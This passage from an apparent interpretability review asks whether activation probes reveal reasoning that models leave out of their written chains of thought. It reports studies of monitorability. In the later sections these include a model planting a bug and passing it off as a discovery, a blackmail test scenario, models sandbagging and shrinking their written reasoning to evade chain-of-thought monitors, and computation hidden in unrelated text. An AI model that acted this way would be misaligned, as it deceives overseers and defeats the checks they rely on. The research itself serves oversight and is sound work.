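The probe beat guessing by 26.4 points, but BERT gained 19.1 points, or 72% as much, from the question alone. Only the remaining 7.3 points could reflect hidden content. With 1,000 problems, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The probe's figure is for its best layer, so it may be slightly too high.

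These 7.3 points reflect information that is in the activations but that BERT fails to extract. A reader that is better at maths could still extract it. The information can't concern the written reasoning, because there was none yet. At the end of the trace, the probe's accuracy was 75.9%, so the chain of thought had not improved its predictions. On easier algebra problems, accuracy did improve, from 60% to 69.4%.

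BERT sometimes did better than the probe. On algebra problems answered by the other model, Mistral-7B, BERT led by up to 2.6 points from 60% to 90% of the way through the trace. Afzal and colleagues noticed that when Mistral was wrong, it often wrote that the question or its answer options might be faulty, which a text classifier can easily detect.

### Gaps against stronger and weaker readers

The main experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues include no text reader. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 77% of one model's intermediate answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would achieve that accuracy. In a test of how early the probe could predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct, its accuracy peaked at 79% and was lower at every earlier position. Accuracy understates how well this probe performs, because its training gave less weight to correct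 answers, which were more common. The AUROC of 0.84 for the same model and dataset is better evidence that the activations carry information about correctness.

Other studies have compared probes with methods that use only the text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier based only on word frequencies. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of sentences that check earlier work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a language model fine-tuned on the same tokens. Kirin studied Ouro, a small model that runs its layers four times for every token.

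| Study and model | Text so far | Probe | Text reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | up to an intermediate answer | 0.84 | not run |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | first step | 0.787 | 0.590 (word frequencies) |
| Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | whole trace | 0.81 | 0.78 (eleven features) |
| Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | whole trace | 0.81 | 0.77 (eleven features) |
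| Kirin, Ouro | first 48 tokens | 0.758 | about the same (language model) |

All scores are AUROC for predicting a correct answer. The probe's advantage over text-based predictors is largest against the weakest predictor and disappears against the only one that is a modern language model. The studies used different models and tasks, so this pattern is only suggestive. Yuan and colleagues overstate their result by calling their gap of 0.20 concealment, because a predictor based on word counts cannot capture the argument in the text. Their probe's score also came from only 89 traces, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84. Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a gap below 0.05 would not count as evidence of extra information in the activations, and both of their gaps were smaller than that.

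Correctness is an awkward target for showing that activations hold information beyond the written text, because a reader that can solve a maths problem can check the answer without access to the model. The model's own assessment of its answer might be harder to infer from the text, but these studies train their probes on whether the answer is correct, which can differ from that assessment.

### The attempt or the problem

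A probe that predicts success could be detecting how well the current attempt is going or how hard the problem is. Difficulty is a property of the question rather than the reasoning, but it will predict failures well if the model usually fails on hard problems.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, works out how the two combine. AUROC compares pairs made of one right and one wrong attempt. Let $\lambda$ be the share of these pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. Then

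$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for both attempts in a within-problem pair, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Suppose 5% of pairs are within-problem, and ranking by difficulty orders the other pairs correctly 87% of the time. The pooled AUROC is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.87, or about 0.85, even though the score cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. Many studies use one attempt per problem, so they have no within-problem pairs and $\lambda$, the share of such pairs, is zero.

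Problem difficulty alone can produce scores that high. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This measure uses nothing from the trace itself, but its AUROC was 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range that Bulut found in published probe studies.

To separate the two readings, Bulut used a public collection of reasoning traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 256 traces for each of 128 maths problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within problems, it scored 0.496, which is no better than chance, and it did not improve at any point tested up to 512 tokens. Only 22 of the problems had enough right and wrong attempts for the within-problem test. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did slightly better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens, but the signal was concentrated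 in three problems. In two of those, the failed traces were much shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had answered without reasoning.

This is strong evidence that an attempt's outcome can't be predicted from its opening tokens. It is weaker evidence about later positions, such as the intermediate answers that Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied, where the model has more reasoning to assess. Bulut predicts that their results would also shrink substantially under a within-problem test.

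Other studies also find a difficulty signal. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trained difficulty probes on four models, and their readings ranked problems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.926. Surface features explained about half of the variation in the readings. Steering one model along the probe's direction changed the probe's readings in later layers but not the length of the reasoning, so that direction may not control how long the model reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) could still read difficulty while reasoning models were writing solutions to programming problems. After removing the effect of trace length, its probes explained 22% to 37% of the variation at their best.

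Yuan and colleagues also compared attempts at the same problem. In four ordinary models, the probe gave wrong attempts higher error scores than right ones, with effect sizes from 0.13 to 0.69. In the one reasoning model, the difference went slightly the other way and was not significant, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. Using the probe to pick the best of several attempts also tests it within a problem. Among 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's pick was right 62% of the time, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice.

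Kirin's probe gives clearer evidence that activations hold information about the attempt itself. It compared right and wrong attempts at the same logic question, using the first 48 tokens of attempts that had not yet stated an answer, and ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. On a second set of questions, the fine-tuned language model did about as well at comparing attempts at the same question, so a capable reader could also recognise this information from the text.

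A probe that tracked the reasoning closely should also be able to locate the step that ruined it. Subhnil and colleagues found such steps by restarting wrong traces from many points, usually 8 or 16 times each, and marking the first step from which the success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the trace. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step did not beat a rule that picked a late step based on the trace's length in any of 10 runs. An average of five such probes did beat the rule in one of two training set-ups. The task is hard partly because the definition depends on what happens later in the trace, which a probe reading only the earlier steps doesn't have access to.

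### An answer before the trace states it

Predicting which answer a model will give comes closer to the model's own reasoning, because the target is the model's conclusion, right or wrong. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and another large reasoning model, GPT-OSS 120B, on questions with four options. They cut the traces at many points and predicted the final letter in three ways:

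- A probe used the activations up to the cut.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, which they call forced answering.
- A second language model, the monitor, read the trace up to the cut and judged which answer it was heading for.

An ordinary linear probe at a single token predicted R1's answers on MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, with 31.9% accuracy, compared with about 28% for chance. A probe that learned which earlier tokens to draw on and pooled their activations reached 88.0% across all positions. The answer can therefore be readable from the trace's activations as a whole without being present at every token.

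On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the model keeps weighing the options in writing after its answer is settled. On the much harder GPQA Diamond, all three methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues also measured the difference in how the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

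However, the monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to make no prediction until the trace leaned towards an answer. The gap therefore measures how late the answer becomes apparent in the trace, not how early a reader could have guessed it. On an easy question, a well-informed reader could guess a strong model's answer before seeing any reasoning, because the model will probably choose the correct option. Forced answering is a fairer comparison, because the model gets the same text and may use everything it knows. When the two methods disagreed near the start of R1's MMLU traces, forced answering was right more often than the probe. But a label has to be usable by someone without the model, so we still need to test a different model of similar ability, trained to predict R1's answers.

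A probe that solved the question itself would fail to predict the model's answer when the model is wrong. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, looked at these cases in Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model answered incorrectly, the probe gave the model's wrong letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time. At points where the trace had not yet mentioned any option by letter, the probe's accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the most common letter.

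This result supports the second premise better than any of the correctness probes, because the probe followed this model's conclusion rather than the truth. But it wasn't compared with a strong text reader. The only text reader was a rule that repeated the last letter mentioned, which beat always guessing the most common letter by 17.5 points, compared with 62.8 for the probe across all positions. A wrong answer can also be predictable from the text, if the question has a tempting wrong option or the model has already started to argue for it in the trace.

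In the same study, Han, Kim and Jeon warn that such a probe may detect the option a model is about to name rather than its final answer. Just before a model names an option, its activations must hold what it needs to write that name, even if it is about to reject the option. They tested this on logic puzzles with Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote out its reasoning but did not use its thinking mode. At the token before the first mention of a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that candidate with 96.6% accuracy. A second probe, trained on the final answer at the same positions, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Accuracy on the final answer was still at chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion named it, but reached 85.7% one token before. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, by contrast, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. The two experiments differed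 in too many ways to tell why.

Probes for choices other than answers also give mixed results. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call an external tool from its activations before the reasoning began. Steering along the predictive direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, although a reader could often guess from the request alone whether a tool is needed. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, did compare its probe with a text-only baseline. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68, statistically no better than the baseline's 0.631. It rose to 0.976 only at the end, when the activations may simply reflect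 the explanation the model has just written.

### Directions for backtracking

Backtracking, where a model abandons a step and tries something else, is visible in the trace. To study what precedes it, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched for features on the tokens leading up to "wait" that raised or lowered its probability. Steering with these features produced several behaviours, including starting over, recalling earlier knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. An output label such as "promotes 'wait'" would be accurate for many of these features but would not show how they differ.

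*Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer through each trace and found "wait" both before and after the point where that probability jumps. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new consideration, while after it, the model is usually checking or restating a result. A reader could often use the rest of the sentence to tell these uses apart, but only once the model has written it.

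A model that never learned to reason at length may still pick up early signs of backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived steering directions from activations at tokens shortly before a backtrack, often at the start of the preceding sentence. It did this on the same traces for both a reasoning model and its base model, the version before reasoning training, and concludes that training repurposes directions the base model already had. Because the base model did not write these traces, whatever its activations register before a backtrack must come from reading them. A useful direction in those activations therefore counts against the idea that the cue exists only in the reasoning model's activations.

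*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tested a similar idea by combining two models. The base model wrote the text, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step should come next, and a steering vector pushed the base model to produce it. This recovered some of the reasoning model's advantage, but the amount depended strongly on whether the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating another model's traces. Evidence from one kind of reasoning model may therefore not apply to the other, and many of the probe studies used only models trained by imitation.

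Any direction for backtracking might represent the word "wait" rather than doubt, as Ma and colleagues found with many candidate reasoning features. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two directions to distinguish these possibilities. The backtracking direction came from contrasting the model's final answers with answers it proposed midway, and the confidence direction tracked the model's confidence. Steering with the confidence direction changed how likely the model was to write a backtracking word, but steering with the backtracking direction did not effectively change the model's stated confidence. This asymmetry would be surprising if the confidence direction only promoted "wait".

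Boppana and colleagues also linked confidence with backtracking. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, their probe was at least 90% confident in one answer from the first step to the last. Those traces had fewer turning points, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, with 0.020 per step compared with 0.045 in the rest. Hard questions could cause both the lower confidence and the turning points. If shifts in confidence led to backtracking, the two should occur close together within a trace, but the results on timing were inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift, but it did not on GPQA Diamond, and the pattern changed with the length of the window used for the comparison.

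### One question per probe

Even when a probe predicts better than any reader of the text, what its score means depends on the labels used to train it. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same layers of Qwen3-8B, one to predict whether a trace ended correctly and the other to predict how often continuations of a wrong trace succeeded. They compared wrong traces that had become unrecoverable partway through with wrong traces that the model could still have rescued at every point tested. The first probe gave the unrecoverable trace the higher score 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The two probes therefore support opposite conclusions about which failures look worse in the activations, though they also differed in other training choices, so the labels may not fully explain the disagreement.

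A probe therefore can't replace unsupervised feature labelling. To probe for an unwritten 408, a researcher must already know to look for 408. Even an incomplete feature label may suggest something to probe for. Without one, researchers depend on their own suspicions. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often don't mention in their traces a hint that influenced their answer. Training a probe to detect that influence requires examples in which someone has already identified the hint.

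## How much of the computation concerns reasoning, and how much of that is written down

The third premise of the case for breakdown is that most of what reasoning models compute consists of states that a reader cannot recognise in the text. Even many successful probes can't establish how common these states are, and whether the premise is true depends on what is being counted.

In the earlier example of a floor 17 tiles wide and 24 tiles long, suppose 40 features are active at the equals sign in "17 × 24 =", all at right angles to one another. Of these, 34 track grammar and formatting and supply 85 of the activation's 100 units of squared length. Five concern floors and supply 10 units, and one represents the unwritten result, 408, and supplies 5. The unwritten result therefore accounts for 2.5% of the features, none of the written tokens, and 5% of the squared length, a measure close to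 what researchers mean by a share of the variance. But if swapping it for another number changes the answer, and swapping any other feature doesn't, it has all of the causal effect.

Researchers have made measurements that bear on each of these shares, though in different models and mostly on text other than reasoning traces.

### At most a tenth of the variance

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the most detailed figures, which are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It splits each activation into its J-space part, which a sparse sum of J-lens word directions can express, and a remainder. The researchers estimated how many word directions are in use at once by rebuilding activations from an increasing number of them, stopping when the next one helped less than a random direction would. The median count is near zero in the first third of the network and levels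 off at about 25 in the middle layers, though the count varies with the context.

The usual measure of how much of an activation $h$ a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ captures is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Any set of 25 directions will explain some of the variance, so the researchers subtracted the score of a random set of the same size. The difference was at most 10% in every layer they tested. The figure for single concepts is lower. They took the activation after "Tell me about" and a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and found that a median of 6% to 7% of the variance was in the J-space.

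Similarly, only a small fraction of the features in an SAE had directions that lined up with the J-space. The others were mostly about low-level syntax and bookkeeping, and a reader can usually recognise grammar in a passage. So if these features are typical, the third premise is false when we measure computation by number of features, and probably also when we measure it by variance.

That conclusion applies to ordinary text. Galichin and colleagues' experiments suggest that a dictionary trained on web pages may miss features for doubt or backtracking. The count also weights a feature for commas the same as one that holds the result of a calculation.

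### Twenty-five words or one idea

The figure of 25 counts each word direction as a separate item. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues question whether that is the right unit. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. They note that most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. They think the J-space count may be too high because the method extracts output tokens, and several tokens can describe one object or scene.

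An experiment with word lists supports them. Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words while the researchers checked which of the words were among the lens's top 25 at each comma. With unrelated words, about six of the words already read appeared somewhere in the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens could show only as many individual animal names. When the list switched to colours, the animal names dropped out of the top 25 within a few words.

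Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the first version of the paper didn't demonstrate all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, which they regard as a signature of conscious access in people. The experiment that blended two countries' embeddings partly answers this. In another added test, the model's performance fell moderately when it did arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept in mind. Dehaene and colleagues accept that capacity is limited but think it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

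For the third premise, the difference in units matters more than the comparison with people. Twenty-five directions may amount to one or two ideas per layer. A labeller would then have fewer things to name than if each direction were a separate thought, but would have to recognise that "whale", "shark" and "submarine" belong together.

### How a small part can decide the answer

Variance measures how large a component is, which says little about whether later layers respond to it. *Verbalizable Representations* tests this by feeding single directions into the next MLP layer. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 at layer $\ell$, its gain is

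$$g(v) = \frac{\|\mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\|}{\mathrm{median}_u\,\|\mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\|}$$

where the directions $u$ are random. In the middle layers, the gain of J-lens directions rose to about 10. It stayed near 1 for the directions that single neurons write, and was also close to that for the half of SAE features least aligned with the J-space.

Suppose 8 of an activation's 100 units of squared length are in the J-space, and the MLP layer has a gain of 10 for that part and 1 for the rest. Squared length scales with the square of the gain, so the two outputs have squared lengths of 800 and 92, and the J-space part supplies about 90% of the total. This is only an illustration, because the real layer isn't linear and the researchers measured each direction alone. Still, the measured gain is large enough for a component with under a tenth of the variance to supply most of the layer's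 output.

Some attention heads also seem to specialise in carrying J-space content between positions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's predicted next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

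The J-space part also affects what the model reports much more than the remainder does. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of, say, a sport and then name it, and swapped its choice for another just before it answered. Swapping only the J-space part of the concept put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder, rescaled to the same size.

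### Tasks that fail without the J-space

To measure the causal share more broadly, the researchers removed much of the J-space. At every token, across a band of layers, they deleted the activation's components along the ten strongest J-lens directions. They kept the directions for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would impair reasoning but not the model's ability to say the answer. The heaviest version covered the widest band of layers.

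| Task | Sonnet 4.5 under heavy ablation |
|---|---|
| Two-step factual questions | Close to zero, from near-perfect |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, sentiment, judging grammar | At or near its normal score |
| Open-ended trivia, analogies, ciphers, summaries, translation, sonnets | Well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
| School maths (GSM8K), answered directly | Much larger loss than with written steps |
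| School maths (GSM8K), with written steps | Substantially more robust |

On ordinary documents, the ablation changed the predicted next token much less than on the two-step questions. The predictions it did disrupt often depended on something the model had to infer about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. So the J-space has little causal effect on most next-token predictions, but the answers to some kinds of question depend on it almost entirely.

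In tests of factual recall, the model could still pick the right option on MMLU, but it did badly on trivia questions that gave no options to choose from. Recognising a fact may need less of the J-space than retrieving it does.

The maths result is the most relevant to reasoning models. The researchers explain it by saying that written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to carry in the J-space. A longer answer also gives the model more chances to recover from a damaged step, which could explain part of the difference. On either explanation, a model that writes its steps out depends less on any one unwritten result. This weakens the third premise for the models it is about, as long as they keep writing their steps out.

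### The J-space is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning

None of these figures directly measures how much computation concerns reasoning, because the J-space holds other things too. For example, a list of animals fills it with animal names. A word in the J-space may also play no part in the task at hand. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and had to do one of four kinds of task. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. The swap had no effect when the model had to detect an inserted French sentence or continue the passage, which it still did in Spanish.

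The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The unwritten character counts that determine line breaks are a similar case. The researchers therefore warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space.

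The lens is also approximate. In the early part of the middle band, the SAE features most aligned with the J-space had higher gains than the J-lens directions. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's real workspace directions don't correspond exactly to single words. The 10% figure could therefore overstate or understate the share of computation about reasoning.

The third premise also requires that a reader can't recognise the states in question, and being in the J-space doesn't guarantee that. In one test, the model saw a series of choices between A and B, learned that the last choice had made it happy or sad, and had to choose again. The lens showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping the two directions reversed the model's choice. This state is a decision about what to do next, so it concerns the model's own reasoning, but anyone who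 read the prompt could predict it.

### A suspicion the model often writes down

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to predict from the prompt, and the researchers measured how often the model wrote it down. They used six versions of the scenario in which an assistant facing shutdown could blackmail an executive. Across 180 runs, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed 28 J-lens directions for words such as "fictional", "simulation" and "mock", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

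The model's suspicion affected its behaviour and was usually written in the trace. Its effect on blackmail was limited, since the model still refused in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds. An accurate account of the refusals therefore has to mention both the model's suspicion and its principles, and both often appeared in the trace.

Models left other assessments out of their text at the moment they mattered. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read them, but the model ignored the results in its reply and did not mention a suspected attack. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. An input labeller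 with only the text up to that word would have had little evidence of it. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that such states occur but not how often. Anthropic reports that in a later model, Claude Mythos 5, awareness of evaluations and reasoning about being graded are both significant and "not always verbalized".

### How far models get without writing

The remaining measure is the number of tokens in the reasoning trace. If a model needs a long trace to solve a problem, much of its reasoning has to pass through the text, where a labeller can find it. But the trace's length can be a poor guide to how much of the important reasoning is written down, since some models keep writing long after a probe can read the answer from their activations. A better test is to stop the model from writing any reasoning and see which problems it can still solve.

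Evaluators often express the result as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, on which the model succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a LessWrong post, does this for the model OpenAI released in September 2026. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to the success rate at each task length $t$:

$$p(t) = \sigma\!\left(-a\,\ln\frac{t}{t_{50}}\right)$$

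Here $t_{50}$ is the horizon and $a$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With the post's main estimates of $t_{50} = 18.7$ minutes and $a = 0.554$, the model would solve 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half and about 26% of tasks that take two hours.

The horizon is hard to estimate because GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. It failed so few long tasks that the curve is nearly flat. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail all of them.

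| Model and method | Horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, same suite of benchmarks | 3.0 minutes (0.84 to 62) |
| GPT-6 Astra, real benchmarks with short answers | 150 minutes, with no useful upper limit |
| GPT-6 Astra, with ten imaginary benchmarks | 18.7 minutes (8 to 60) |
| GPT-6 Astra, without the benchmarks it had mastered | 9.2 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AI Security Institute, competition maths | 3.6 minutes |
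| GPT-6 Astra, UK AI Security Institute, competition maths | 30.9 minutes |

The researchers' best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter on the post objected that the data don't justify assuming complete failure on the imaginary tasks, and would say only that any horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In it, the UK institute, a government body that tests AI models, notes that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training. Individual estimates are therefore unreliable, but Astra is well above its predecessors in almost all of them.

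Astra's performance also varies widely between tasks, which the single horizon doesn't show. It scored 100% on questions that chain together up to ten lookups, where GPT-5.5 scored 63%, and 77% on competition maths, up from 39%. But it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the puzzles in KenKen, a similar game with arithmetic. A chain of ten lookups has nine intermediate results, and Astra evidently doesn't need to write any of them down. A capable reader could look up the same results, so they could still be recognisable. But a labeller would have to solve the problem to name them, so labelling gets harder as the problems do.

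Anthropic has seen the same trend. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in its chain of thought. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on monitoring activations directly.

### What the text leaves out even when there is a trace

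Newer models also have more control over the reasoning they do write down. OpenAI tested this by giving models a problem together with a rule for their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about something else while answering a quiz question. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and then it answered correctly. It retrieved the answer while writing unrelated text, much as Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting.

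A model can use this control to defeat a monitor, a second model that reads the trace for signs of misconduct. When OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose and to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. In a separate test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. The monitor caught every successful attack until the instructions mentioned that something was reading the chain of thought. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks at the highest effort setting came with no written reasoning.

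Even sincere reasoning may be harder to read in Astra than in its predecessors. The UK institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style and more often uses unclear phrases, though some would probably make sense with more context. A token count includes all of this as written reasoning, whether or not a reader can follow it.

Long computations still have to go through the text. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol maths problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told them to work on these secretly during a programming task. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor that saw everything the model wrote and did always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, argues that a model can write down the innocent parts of a plan and leave out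 only what would give it away. The maths test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor was looking for any irrelevant maths, and the innocent parts of a plan may look relevant to the task.

Two other results suggest that models have to write out their reasoning when a problem is harder. The post *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes an experiment in which eleven models readily followed simple hints but wrote out their reasoning when a hint required computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Together with the maths test, these results suggest that a model can do short computations without writing them down but has to write out longer ones, and that the boundary between the two moves with the model's ability. If the boundary for competition maths really went from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes between Sol and Astra,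 many computations that used to be written out no longer need to be.

On the evidence from these models, the third premise is false as a general claim about reasoning models, but it could become true of many problems. A model that needs hours' worth of written steps for one problem writes most of its intermediate results in text a labeller can read, but it may solve a half-hour problem with only the question and answer in the text.

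### Disputed causes

Whether the boundary will keep moving depends on what caused it to move. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing when their base model predicts text better, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call measures of unwritten reasoning and of this control imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

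One change in Astra's architecture bears directly on unwritten reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model makes a little use of recurrent depth, which lets a model reuse some of its layers before it writes a token. OpenAI says this had little effect and attributes the loss of monitorability to greater capability. The commentary argues that the loss is too large for that explanation. Its author would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from capability alone, but the UK institute measured 30.9. Contamination may have inflated that measurement, and the argument depends heavily on it, so the question remains open. The commentary also points out that control over the chain of thought has increased since March, when an OpenAI paper found that reinforcement learning reduced it.

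### Reasoning steps with no text of their own

A latent-reasoning model feeds internal vectors back into itself as reasoning steps. In a depth-recurrent design, it does this at a single token. The model turns the text into a vector $e$, starts from a state $s_0$, and applies the same group of layers $F$ repeatedly:

$$s_{r+1} = F(s_r, e), \qquad r = 0, 1, \dots, R-1$$

The model produces the next token from only the last state, $s_R$. The Ouro model in Kirin's study uses $R = 4$. More loops add computation per token without lengthening the text.

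Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", removes the tokens between steps. The model uses its final vector $h_t$ as the next input, instead of picking a token and using that token's embedding. It can take several such steps before it switches back to writing tokens.

Much more information can pass from one step to the next this way. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 16 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. The model won't use all of that capacity, but it no longer has to reduce each step to a word that a person could read.

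For an input label, the difficulty is that several steps share the same text. In a looped model, a feature's strength depends on the loop $r$ as well as the text $x$, so the claim behind a label $E$ has to become

$$f(x, r) > 0 \iff (x, r) \in [\![E]\!]$$

Suppose a looped model worked through "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" by computing 21, 42 and 49 on successive loops, with one feature for each result. All three features would be active at the equals sign, so an explainer that saw only snippets would have the same evidence for each from this calculation. Comparing many calculations could reveal that one feature tracks the first operation and another the second. But a scorer would still need to know on which loop this model finishes each operation, which can't be determined from the text.

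A step's content may still be easier to label than its timing. If the feature for 21 is also active where ordinary text contains "21", its usual label will still apply, as "the number nine" did for the feature active during "crookedly". This works only if the model represents a number the same way when reading it and when computing it. In a Coconut model, the vector fed back in replaces a word's embedding but needn't resemble any of them. The model can still turn the vector into word probabilities, because its output layer accepts any final vector, so an output-grounded reading is at least possible. But the resulting words may reflect what the model would say if it stopped there, rather than what the next step will do with the vector.

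In Kirin's comparison on Ouro, a text reader did about as well as the probe. This is only mildly reassuring, because Ouro still writes out its reasoning, and predicting whether an answer is right is much easier than naming the steps that led to it.

Tokens unrelated to the problem can have a similar effect to extra loops. The researchers who estimated Astra's time horizon added a line of counting (1, 2, 3...) after each question and again allowed no written reasoning. On competition maths, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points with 10 numbers, 9.5 with 100 and 12.4 with 500. The gain grew with the length of the count, so it probably came from the extra positions at which the model could compute, not just from the change in instructions. The gain was smaller or absent on most other benchmarks, and on one about numerical strategy, accuracy fell by 14.2 points with 10 numbers.

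If Astra uses those positions for the maths problem, some of its features are active on "298, 299, 300" because of an equation several hundred tokens earlier. The snippets would all contain lists of consecutive numbers, so an explainer could reasonably label the features "counting".

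## Reading activations as sentences without matching text

An explainer that compares snippets of counting can't find an equation several hundred tokens earlier, but the activation on "300" may still contain information about that equation. Since 2024, several groups have given activations directly to a language model and had it describe them in sentences. These methods need no corpus of matching passages, so they are the main proposed replacement for input labels. They would help identify a model's states about its own reasoning only if the descriptions contain information that a capable reader could not infer from the text.

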